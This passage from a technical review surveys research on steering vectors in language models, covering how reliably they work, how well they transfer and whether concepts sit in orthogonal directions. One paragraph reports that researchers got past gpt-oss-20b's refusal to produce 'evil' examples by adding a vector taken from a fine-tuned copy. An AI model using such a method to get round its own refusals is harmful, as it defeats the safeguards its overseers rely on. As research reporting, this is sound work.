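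Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several the slope was negative for almost half the questions. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 1, so the average alone would make the vector look successful.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. A vector might work better when the answer showing the trait was labelled "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the data used to make the vectors, but balancing can't make the model equally responsive to the vector on every input. In other datasets, the labels explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

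### From a multiple-choice answer to free text

Tan and colleagues' measure can also rise without any visible change in behaviour. Suppose the answer that shows the trait scores 6 points below the other answer, and steering reduces the gap to 3. If the model chooses only between these two, the probability of the trait rises from 0.2% to 4.7%. That is a large change in score, but the model will still nearly always give the other answer.

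Free text is a harder test than multiple choice because the model has to express the trait over many tokens and stay coherent. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, note that earlier work found a general correlation between multiple-choice results and expression of the trait in free text, but that multiple-choice tests can't detect a loss of fluency. Multiple-choice results can therefore help researchers decide which vectors to test on free text, but they can't replace that test.

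Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering on free text. They made persona vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using short questions such as "How can someone improve their public speaking skills?". They then tuned the layer and strength to express each style as strongly as possible while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

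Some styles failed even on the kind of question used to make the vectors. The vectors worked well in both models for bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals. They worked badly for rhyme, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer format, conditional expressions and the third person. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the successful styles are close to how models already write and affect the whole text. A rhyme matters mostly at the end of a line, whereas a fixed vector affects every token. Emoji worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

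### Rewording the prompt and changing the task

Someone who deploys a steering vector will use it on prompts that differ from the ones it came from. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether vectors still work when the prompt is reworded, using six models with seven to nine billion parameters and 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its plural. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without any. Each task had eight wordings, from "The opposite of {X} is" to "antonym({X}) =", and Nadaf tried the vector from each wording on the other seven.

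For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies include:

| Task | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Plural | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Synonym | 0.357 | 0.316 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |

Most vectors lost little accuracy. Spanish had the largest drop, mainly because of a few wordings that had already produced weak vectors. These accuracies are all for the best layer and strength, so they are somewhat optimistic.

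The angle between two vectors for the same task barely predicted whether one would work in place of the other. A model's performance on the task without steering predicted success much better, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models. This suggests that the vectors mostly activate abilities the model already has.

Changing the task weakened steering more than changing the wording did. When Subbiah and colleagues used their style vectors to steer summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Vectors for writing in the second person and for adding headers transferred poorly in both models. A few styles became stronger, and the tweet style became much stronger. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because one judge rated answers to the original questions and another, using a different scale, rated the summaries and emails.

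Tan and colleagues had tried an intermediate test, keeping the questions but adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well without the instructions usually worked with them too, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a limitation because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

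In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding vectors made from English examples often still produced answers that expressed the concept when the prompt was in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. But those answers were less fluent and less relevant than the ones in English, so measuring only whether the concept is expressed overstates how well the vectors transfer.

### Traits that resist steering

A vector can fail to strengthen a trait because the model resists the change, or because the model already shows the trait strongly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) separates these cases for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100. A trait counts as natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait that starts below 70 is steerable if steering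 adds at least 10 points, and intractable if steering adds less or the method can't produce a usable vector.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

The count of 6 includes "evil", for which gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to make a vector. Few traits were truly resistant in either model. Many more were natural, including all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented. Steering most affected hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models show little by default.

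We can learn little about the limits of steering from the natural traits, because Zeng and colleagues only tried to strengthen them. A trait that already scores 90 can't rise by more than 10 points, but subtracting the vector might lower it a lot. The labels also depend on scores from gpt-oss-20b, which judged its own answers as well as Qwen's. On three traits in a third model, gpt-oss-20b's scores followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's.

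### Predicting whether a vector will work

Testing a vector at many layers and strengths takes a lot of computation, so it would help to predict the result from the activations used to make it. Bhattarai and Alhanai tried this on 38 multiple-choice datasets in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples).

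Here v is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. The ratio is high when the groups are far apart relative to the spread within each. If v has length 2 and each group has a total variance of 4, the ratio is 2²/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Doubling the distance between the means raises it to 2.

Across all the models, datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, measured by the slope that Tan and colleagues used. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 within single models, and was 0.74 after allowing for differences between datasets or between layers.

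Some of this correlation may arise because a longer v raises the ratio and, at a given multiplier, also pushes the activation further, which tends to give a steeper slope. The length of v can't explain all of it, because another predictor, the average cosine between v and the differences for individual pairs, doesn't depend on length, and its correlations were almost as high, at 0.63 to 0.82. Braun had found the same measure useful in Llama models.

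To find out what the ratio indicates, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from known directions. The ratio was higher when the difference of means pointed closer to the feature's true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but it was unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. Vectors may therefore often fail because the examples give a poor estimate of the direction, in which case cleaner examples could help. However, the experiment on real models shows only a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that raising the ratio makes a vector steer better.

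### Causing a behaviour and explaining it

When adding a vector produces a behaviour, the vector is sufficient to cause it, but the model may not use the same direction when it behaves that way on its own. Suppose a later layer triggers a behaviour whenever the sum of an activation's two entries is large. In ordinary text, the second entry is always zero, so only the first affects the behaviour. Adding (0, 1) still works exactly as well as adding (1, 0).

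Removing a direction from ordinary activations can tell these cases apart. In the example, setting the first entry to zero stops the behaviour, while setting the second to zero changes nothing. A real model might have a second way to produce the behaviour, so it could still normally use a direction even if removing that direction has no effect. But the evidence that a model uses a direction is much stronger when adding and removing it both change the behaviour than when it has only been added.

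In practice, many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so a vector that works may not be one the model normally uses. Nadaf cites a study by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour. The model probably doesn't normally use all of them. Nadaf also cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that steering can act through "dormant pathways", separate from where the model seems to store the information.

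Nadaf's results show that a successful edit may reveal little about what the model represents. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens could almost never find the right answer in the unsteered model's activations at any layer. Steering got the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to name a word's first letter 96% of the time, but the lens had the right letter among its top ten tokens for only 4.7% of the words. A small neural network trained as a probe could find the answer in five of the ten cases. When applied to the steering vectors themselves, the lens gave mostly meaningless tokens. Nadaf concludes that the vectors start a computation that later layers complete, rather than supplying the answer. That fits the evidence, but the model might carry out the same computation differently on an ordinary prompt.

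In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom, and claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Random controls matter too, because in one study the paper cites, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

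Adding a vector can cause a behaviour the model normally avoids. Zeng and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-20b evil, but the model wouldn't write evil examples, so they took a vector from a fine-tuned copy and added it to the original. The original then expressed the trait, although some refusals remained in its written reasoning. Its later layers can evidently turn that direction into evil answers, but adding the direction can't show whether it plays any part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

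## Does training lead networks to keep factors apart?

Whether an edit can change one factor without changing the others depends partly on how training arranged the factors. Nobody has a list of the true factors in a real language model, so researchers train small networks on artificial data whose factors they chose, and compare the activations with those factors.

### Dimensions that multiply or add

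Suppose two hidden switches, each on or off, influence a stream of text. To predict the text, a model has to estimate the probability p that the first switch is on and the probability q that the second is on. It could store p and q separately, which takes two dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, call this a factored representation. A joint representation instead stores the probability of every combination:

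(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)).

This takes three dimensions, since the four numbers must sum to 1. The gap widens quickly with more factors. For N factors with three states each, the joint form needs 3^N − 1 dimensions and the factored form needs 2N. With ten factors, that is 59,048 dimensions compared with 20.

The two forms also respond differently to steering. In the factored form, adding (0.1, 0) raises p by 0.1 whatever q is. In the joint form, the same change requires adding 0.1·(q, 1 − q, −q, −(1 − q)), which depends on q. Suppose we compute this vector for q = 0.5 and add it to a state with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9. The four probabilities go from (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.50, 0.10, 0.40, 0.00). The first switch is now on with probability 0.6, as intended, and the second still has probability 0.9. But the probability that both are off is now 0, so the two estimates are no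 longer independent.

### When separate estimates lose nothing

The joint form can represent any set of estimates. The factored form is lossless only if the estimates stay independent of each other as tokens arrive. Shai and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this, conditional independence given the observed token. It means that once the token is known, one can update the estimate for each factor without using the estimates for the others. In their notation, each token x updates the joint estimate through a matrix T^(x), and the condition is

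T^(x) = T₁^(x) ⊗ T₂^(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N^(x).

The tensor product, ⊗, builds a matrix for all the combinations from one small matrix per factor. If the estimates start out independent, updates of this form keep them independent.

For example, suppose the hidden factors are two fair coin flips. The condition holds if a token reveals both results, but fails if it reveals only whether the coins match. After "match", each coin still has a 0.5 probability of heads, but heads on one now implies heads on the other, which two separate probabilities can't represent.

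Factors can meet this requirement without being statistically independent. One factor's output may influence how another changes, so the two can be correlated across the whole dataset, as long as each token contains enough information for the model to update them separately.

### Five hidden processes and 433 tokens

Shai and colleagues generated their data from five small random processes. Three had three hidden states and emitted one of three symbols at each step. The other two had a three-dimensional hidden state borrowed from quantum theory and emitted one of four symbols. Each combination of five symbols got its own token, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, or 433 with a marker for the start of a sequence. The tokens were plain integers that did not indicate which symbols they stood for. A joint representation of the five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one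 varies in 5 × 2 = 10.

The researchers trained four-layer transformers to predict the next token in sequences of eight. The main model's residual stream had 120 entries, too few for the full joint form, so lack of space might have forced the model to compress. They therefore also trained models with up to 480 entries, enough to hold the joint form, and got similar results.

They counted the dimensions in use as the number needed to capture 95% of the variance in the activations. By this measure, the joint form would need 135 dimensions and the factored form 10. The untrained model used about 100. The count fell below 10 early in training and then settled at 11.

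A linear regression could also recover the right estimate for every factor from the activations. The dimension count distinguishes the two forms, but this result alone doesn't. The probability for one factor is a sum of joint probabilities, so a regression can recover it from a joint representation too.

The separation began before the first layer, in the vectors the model assigns to tokens. After training, these vectors varied in about 12 directions, the number that separate codes for the symbols require. Each set of three symbols needs two directions, and each set of four needs three.

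To measure orthogonality, Shai and colleagues varied each factor's symbols in turn while holding the other four sequences fixed. For each fixed setting, they subtracted the average activation, then found the main directions in which the rest varied. The dimensions for the five factors added up to 14, while all the factors together occupied 12, so the factors shared few directions. This comparison can't establish that the directions are at right angles, though, since two lines 53 degrees apart also occupy two dimensions.

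A second measure pairs up the directions of two subspaces, starting with the closest pair, and averages the squared cosines of the angles between them. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it would be 0.36. During training, the score dropped markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only for the first two directions of each factor. In the theory, each factor has two dimensions, and the remaining directions carried little of the variance.

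### Factors that depend on one another

In a second experiment, the five processes formed a chain in which each depended on the symbols emitted by those before it. The factors were now correlated but still conditionally independent given the token. The model again settled at about 10 dimensions, and the regression again recovered all five factors. A flow with a factorised target would have had to mix such factors, as happened with beards and gender. Next-token prediction doesn't reward independent coordinates, so a network can store correlated factors separately without penalty.

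In a third experiment, a random token replaced the true one with probability ε, which broke the condition. A predictor can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and all five estimates should change only if it is, so the estimates depend on each other. In the two-switch example, suppose p and q are both 0.5 and a token meaning "both on" is equally likely to be genuine or noise. Each switch is then on with probability 0.75 and both are on with probability 0.625, whereas independence would give 0.75² = 0.5625. A factored representation loses this difference, so it predicts less well.

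At every noise level ε from 0 to 0.5, the models' activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. For ε up to 0.05, they stayed close to that form. At 0.1 and above, they slowly spread into more dimensions, which let the models predict better, but the variance was still distributed more like the factored form than the joint one.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training tends towards factored solutions even when others predict better. The early stage is good evidence that training finds the factored form easily. But training may just pick up the largest regularities first, and the behaviour of each separate process is a larger regularity here than the correlations that noise creates. Both explanations predict the same sequence of events. Recurrent networks, an older design, showed a weaker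 effect. One with 32 hidden units needed 10 dimensions, and one with 64 needed about 16.

### From synthetic data to real text

These experiments show that predicting the next token can be enough to separate factors, even without labels or a shortage of space. They can't show that ordinary text meets the conditions. For example, "great" in a film review may be sincere or sarcastic, so reading it makes "favourable and sincere" and "hostile and sarcastic" both more likely. This ties sentiment to sincerity, much as "match" ties the two coins together. Nobody knows how common such ties are among the factors that matter for steering.

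Shai and colleagues argue that large models are under even more pressure to factor, because the number of dimensions a joint representation needs grows exponentially with the number of factors. Twenty three-state factors would need about 3.5 billion. This is a strong argument against a fully joint representation, but many intermediate forms are possible. A large model could keep most factors apart and still track the correlations that help prediction most, as the noisy models did. Shai and colleagues measured where activations lie but did not edit them, so independent control of the factors remains untested even in these small models.

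The need to generalize to new combinations is another reason for networks to separate factors. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers a fixed image encoder with linear classifiers trained on some combinations of yes-or-no concepts. The paper requires the classifiers to be right on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from. For k concepts, a permitted set can be as small as k + 1 images: a base image and, for each concept, one image that differs from it only in that concept. With ten concepts, 11 images would have to be enough for the classifiers to get all 1,024 combinations right.

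Uselis and colleagues prove that this is possible only if each image's activation is a sum of one vector per concept, and the changes for different concepts are at right angles to each other. Flipping a concept then adds the same vector whatever the other concepts are, which suits steering.

The requirement of identical probabilities is an acknowledged idealization, and real image models meet it only partly. Sums of concept vectors explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models that came closer to the ideal classified unseen combinations of concepts more accurately.

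Other results suggest when training will mix factors instead. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) studies networks whose neurons can't have negative activations and whose training penalizes large activations and weights. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that represents one of them has to add a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, so two separate neurons add 1² + 1² = 2 to the penalty. If both factors can be −1 at once, a neuron that represents their sum needs a constant of 2, which adds 2² = 4, so separating the factors gives a lower penalty. If their sum never falls below −1.2 in the data, the mixed neuron adds only 1.2² = 1.44, so mixing them gives a lower penalty.

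Dorrell and colleagues found that in small nonlinear networks, removing corners (combinations of extreme factor values) from the data caused neurons to mix factors much more than adding correlations that left every corner in place. A set of face photographs with no bearded women is missing one such corner. However, this finding concerns individual neurons, and factors can share neurons while still having perpendicular directions.

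Kumar, Clune and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared two kinds of small network that draw the same picture, one pixel at a time. The first kind came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second kind by ordinary gradient descent to copy those pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the neurons of the bred networks followed the picture's symmetries and those of the trained networks mostly didn't. Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern fractured and entangled, because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces and ties unrelated concepts together. Changing single weights also changed the picture more meaningfully in the bred networks.

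This result doesn't contradict those of Shai and colleagues. A network that draws one fixed butterfly never has to change the wings separately from the body, whereas their five hidden processes vary in all combinations throughout training. But the butterfly result suggests that a correct output is poor evidence that a network keeps factors separate.

Changing the training objective may help networks keep factors apart. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train an autoencoder to reconstruct a network's activations and penalize the network when the reconstruction is poor, which rewards regular patterns. Networks trained with this penalty drew the butterfly using visibly more symmetric neurons. In a separate test on division modulo 97, a transformer trained with the reconstruction penalty solved held-out problems after about one-twelfth as many training steps as with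 weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. Neither test measured whether one could edit factors separately.

### More features than dimensions

The five processes needed 10 dimensions in a stream of at least 120, so there was room to keep them perpendicular. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions can't do this, and some of its directions must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which they trained small networks to compress and rebuild artificial data. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarizes the setup. Each feature xᵢ is zero with some probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

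h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h has fewer entries than x. The columns of W are the directions of the features. When features were rarely active, training packed more of them into h than it had dimensions, often as opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features, f₁ and f₂, are stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) is exact unless both features are on, in which case h is zero and both appear to be off. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, this error occurs on average once in 10,000 inputs, whereas storing only f₁ would lose f₂ once in 100.

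Superposition is therefore a good way to store rare features, but it makes them hard to edit separately. If only f₂ is on, then h = −1. Adding 1 to turn on f₁ gives h = 0, which turns f₂ off and leaves f₁ off too.

### How much random directions interfere

In a space with many dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that the first of two random unit vectors is (1, 0, …, 0), their cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to 1 and, by symmetry, each average 1/d, so the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

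The earlier estimate of √(k/d) for interference follows from this. When k other features are active at strength 1, a dot-product reading also includes the sum of k such cosines. Their signs are random, so the sum has mean zero and variance k/d. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.06 with 16 active features and 0.5 with 1,024 active features, which is half the strength of a real signal.

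Arranging the directions carefully barely improves on this when there are many more features than dimensions. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that the root-mean-square cosine is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions this is 0.0148, only about 5% below the random value.

Later layers can remove small interference with a threshold. If a layer ignores readings below 0.2, a single active feature will rarely disturb it. But steering may push a direction well beyond its usual strength. At 20 times that strength, the typical disturbance to each of the other readings is 20/64, or about 0.31, which exceeds the threshold.

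The square-root estimate also assumes that the signs of the overlaps are unrelated, so interference depends on how correlated features are arranged. If 100 features that tend to be active together all overlapped our direction by +0.016, their interference would add up to about 1.6 instead of 0.16.

### How correlations arrange the features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with features that have realistic correlations. Each example listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and an autoencoder like the one above had to compress the list and rebuild it. The reading for word i before the ReLU is

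‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ,

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present. For unrelated words, the sum in the middle is noise. But "December" often appears in the same text as "Christmas", so a positive overlap between their directions helps to rebuild "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

When "Beatles" was the only word in the list, the network barely reconstructed it. In 81% of the real examples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives when those other words appeared without "Beatles".

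The same mechanism grouped words by meaning and placed the months in a circle in calendar order. The groups were clear when the network had to compress the words into 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but weight decay strengthened them again. Weight decay has this effect because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. That sum equals the number of features when each feature has its own direction of length 1, but if a few shared dimensions capture most of the correlations, it can be as low as the number of those dimensions.

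This overlap helps prediction but makes features harder to control independently. Adding the "December" direction also raises "Christmas", because the network uses one as evidence for the other. A better readout can remove some of this interference. A separately trained linear decoder recovered the months almost perfectly, explaining 98% of the variance, although no month's direction was perpendicular to the others. As in the two-dimensional example at the start, the effect of an edit depends on whether later layers read the features as this decoder does.

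Correlations also make the overlaps more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained toy models from different random starting points and compared which features ended up close together. The match between models, where 1 is perfect, was 0.17 to 0.18 for uncorrelated features and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations linked all of them. An edit's side effects would therefore depend largely on the random starting point when features are uncorrelated, and mostly on the statistics of the data when they are all correlated.

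### Where the two accounts agree and differ

The accounts of factoring and superposition partly apply to different conditions. The five hidden processes are few and always active, while the features in toy models of superposition are many and usually absent. Prieto and colleagues found that the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular once their network was wide enough. Shai and colleagues used networks that were more than wide enough and trained them without weight decay, so we should expect separate directions there under either account.

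The two arrangements can also coexist. *Spectral Superposition* proves that, under certain conditions, features in the toy models divide into perpendicular groups, with the features inside each group overlapping. In a language model, a few broad factors might similarly occupy perpendicular subspaces, with rarer concepts overlapping inside them. None of these experiments tested that combination.

In the original account of superposition, features overlap because there are too few dimensions for them all to be perpendicular. Shai and colleagues find that activations within one factor's subspace overlap even when dimensions are plentiful, because contexts that lead to similar predictions have similar activations. Forcing those activations apart would remove information.

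They also make different predictions for models that track many factors. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 2,048 perpendicular planes, one for each three-state factor. With more factors than that, a model has to combine some, drop some, or let their subspaces overlap. The experiments with five factors don't show which it would do, but the toy models suggest that this depends on how rare the factors are and how often they occur together.

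## Are the concepts in large language models independent of one another?

Some researchers study orthogonality in trained language models by choosing concepts that people can name, such as gender or the language of a word, and measuring the angles between their directions. Others start from the activations and look for parts that are statistically independent.

### A rule for measuring angles

In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of the final activation h with an output vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h·γ(y)), so the probabilities depend only on these dot products. As with queries and keys in attention, we could stretch the output vectors along one direction and shrink the activations along it to compensate, without changing any probability. The angles between output vectors therefore depend on how we choose to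 measure them.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a rule based on meaning, in which two concepts are causally separable if a word can take every combination of their values. Gender and English versus French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because the same word can't be changed in both ways. A causal inner product replaces the dot product and gives zero for the directions of any two causally separable concepts.

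To find one, they assume that the amounts of two such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly drawn word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (The two might still be correlated in running text, if French texts were more often about men.) This leads to the formula

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The assumption actually allows a whole family of such rules. Park and colleagues chose the simplest and had no principle for preferring it.

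In the earlier two-dimensional example, let the output vectors be a·u + b·w, with u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), where a and b are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The ordinary dot product of u and w is 0.6, but Σ⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), so uᵀΣ⁻¹w = 0. If a and b had a correlation of 0.5 across the vocabulary, the cosine under the new rule would be −0.5. Whether two concepts are orthogonal under this rule therefore depends partly on whether they are correlated across the vocabulary.

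The formula also gives a steering vector, Σ⁻¹u = (1, −0.75). Its dot product with w is zero, so adding it to the final activation strengthens the first concept without changing the relative probabilities of words that differ only in the second. Orthogonality does imply independent control here, but only at the final layer and only if the assumption about the vocabulary holds.

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capitalization and four pairs of languages. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new rule. Many of the exceptions made sense. For example, verb concepts overlapped with one another, and capitalization overlapped with language pairs, perhaps because German capitalizes all its nouns.

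This method needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also different playing cards.

### Categories inside categories

Many concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to them by giving each category a vector with a definite length. Raising "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. They prove that if suitable vectors exist, then under the causal inner product:

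- the vector for animal is orthogonal to mammal − animal;
- the vector for animal is orthogonal to bird − mammal;
- animal − plant is orthogonal to bird − mammal.

The vectors for mammal and bird are not orthogonal, because both contain the vector for animal. If each is the animal vector plus a part specific to that category, and these three vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between mammal and bird is 0.5. The vectors for categories at the same level therefore overlap even when the theory holds exactly.

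Researchers tested how Gemma 2B represents related concepts using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For nouns, a parent category's vector was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's (the cosine was close to zero), as predicted.

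They also calculated how adding the plant-to-animal vector would change the output. The log-odds of animal words over plant words would rise by 5.1 on average, while those of reptile words over mammal words would fall by only 0.06. But the second figure had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs. A shift of 1.2 changes the odds between two words by a factor of more than three, so the effect on individual pairs can be sizeable even though the average is near zero.

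The theory covers only single-token words at the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method for inner layers and for names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player".

### Would anything look orthogonal after this rescaling?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results are weak evidence of what a model has learned. Using the causal inner product is equivalent to multiplying the output vectors by Σ^(−1/2) and then taking ordinary dot products. This multiplication, called whitening, removes all correlations between coordinates and gives each coordinate variance 1. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular to one another.

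Any invented hierarchy would then pass the test. Suppose six tokens have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and we put the first three in a made-up category and the first alone in a subcategory. Under Park and colleagues' definitions, the category's vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the subcategory's is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), is orthogonal to the category's vector, so the made-up hierarchy passes.

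Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are still nearly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on emotions, on categories of unrelated words such as "toaster" and "penguin", and on untrained output vectors. The plots showed much the same geometry as those for animals. Words for joy even centred on zero along the sadness axis, although one would expect them, as opposites, to have negative values.

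Park replied that their plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When Park estimated the vectors for both sadness and joy, their cosine was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, so neither pair is orthogonal. The theory would predict a small positive overlap between two members of one category, such as joy and sadness.

Park agreed that the first experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper adds several. One replaces each parent with a random category, which moves the cosine far from zero. But if a child's vector c is perpendicular to a random category's vector p, then (c − p)·p = −‖p‖², which is never zero. We would therefore expect this result even if all unrelated vectors were perpendicular, so the baseline does not rule that out.

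Another baseline shuffles the output vectors among the tokens, which destroys their meaning but keeps the same words in each category. The cosine stayed near zero, as in the invented hierarchy, because every word in the child category was also in the parent. The most informative test estimates each category from its own random 70% of words, so the words used for the child are no longer all among those used for the parent. The cosine then stayed near zero with the real vectors but not with the shuffled ones.

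This is good evidence that orthogonality within hierarchies reflects meaning. For pairs of unrelated concepts, such as gender and language, a value near zero is still weak evidence, because whitening in a high-dimensional space would probably produce it anyway.

### The overlaps that remain

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality, so they focus on the pairs that still overlap. They used the causal inner product to compare the directions for all 28 pairings of eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Two directions that share a language should overlap, since English-to-French and English-to-German both subtract English. Most directions that shared no language were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps followed known relationships between languages. The Italian-to-Portuguese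 direction, for example, partly separated French text from Spanish text. They conclude that languages are largely separable but not independent in the geometric sense.

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the causal inner product has a practical use by trying to transfer concept directions from one language to another, with and without whitening. As a control, they also whitened with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues as Σ (the amounts of variance) but random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with Σ beat no whitening 50.3% of the time, and whitening with the control matrix beat no whitening 51.0% of the time, so the real directions of Σ didn't help. But neither version noticeably improved the average result, which left no benefit for the directions to explain. The test is therefore only weak evidence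 against the causal inner product.

They also found that concept directions taken from activations lie mostly along directions in which the output vectors vary little, while differences between output vectors lie mostly along directions in which they vary a lot. The formula of Park, Choe and Veitch predicts this kind of shift, because it multiplies an output direction by Σ⁻¹ to get a steering vector, which shrinks the direction where the variance is high and stretches it where it is low.

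### Splitting activations by mutual information

Perpendicular directions can represent factors that always vary together, so we can't tell from these angles whether concepts are statistically independent. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for parts of the activation with little mutual information between them.

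One method rotates the activations and divides the new coordinates into blocks. Training adjusts the rotation to minimise the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block. To see why this helps, suppose a plane holds three features, only one of which can be active at a time, and a third axis holds a separate pair of features. Within the plane, all the data lie along three lines, so neighbours are close. A block that combined one axis of the plane with the third axis would mix the two groups, and the data would spread out, leaving neighbours farther apart.

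This is related to a measure of dependence called total correlation:

total correlation = (sum of the blocks' entropies) − (entropy of the whole activation).

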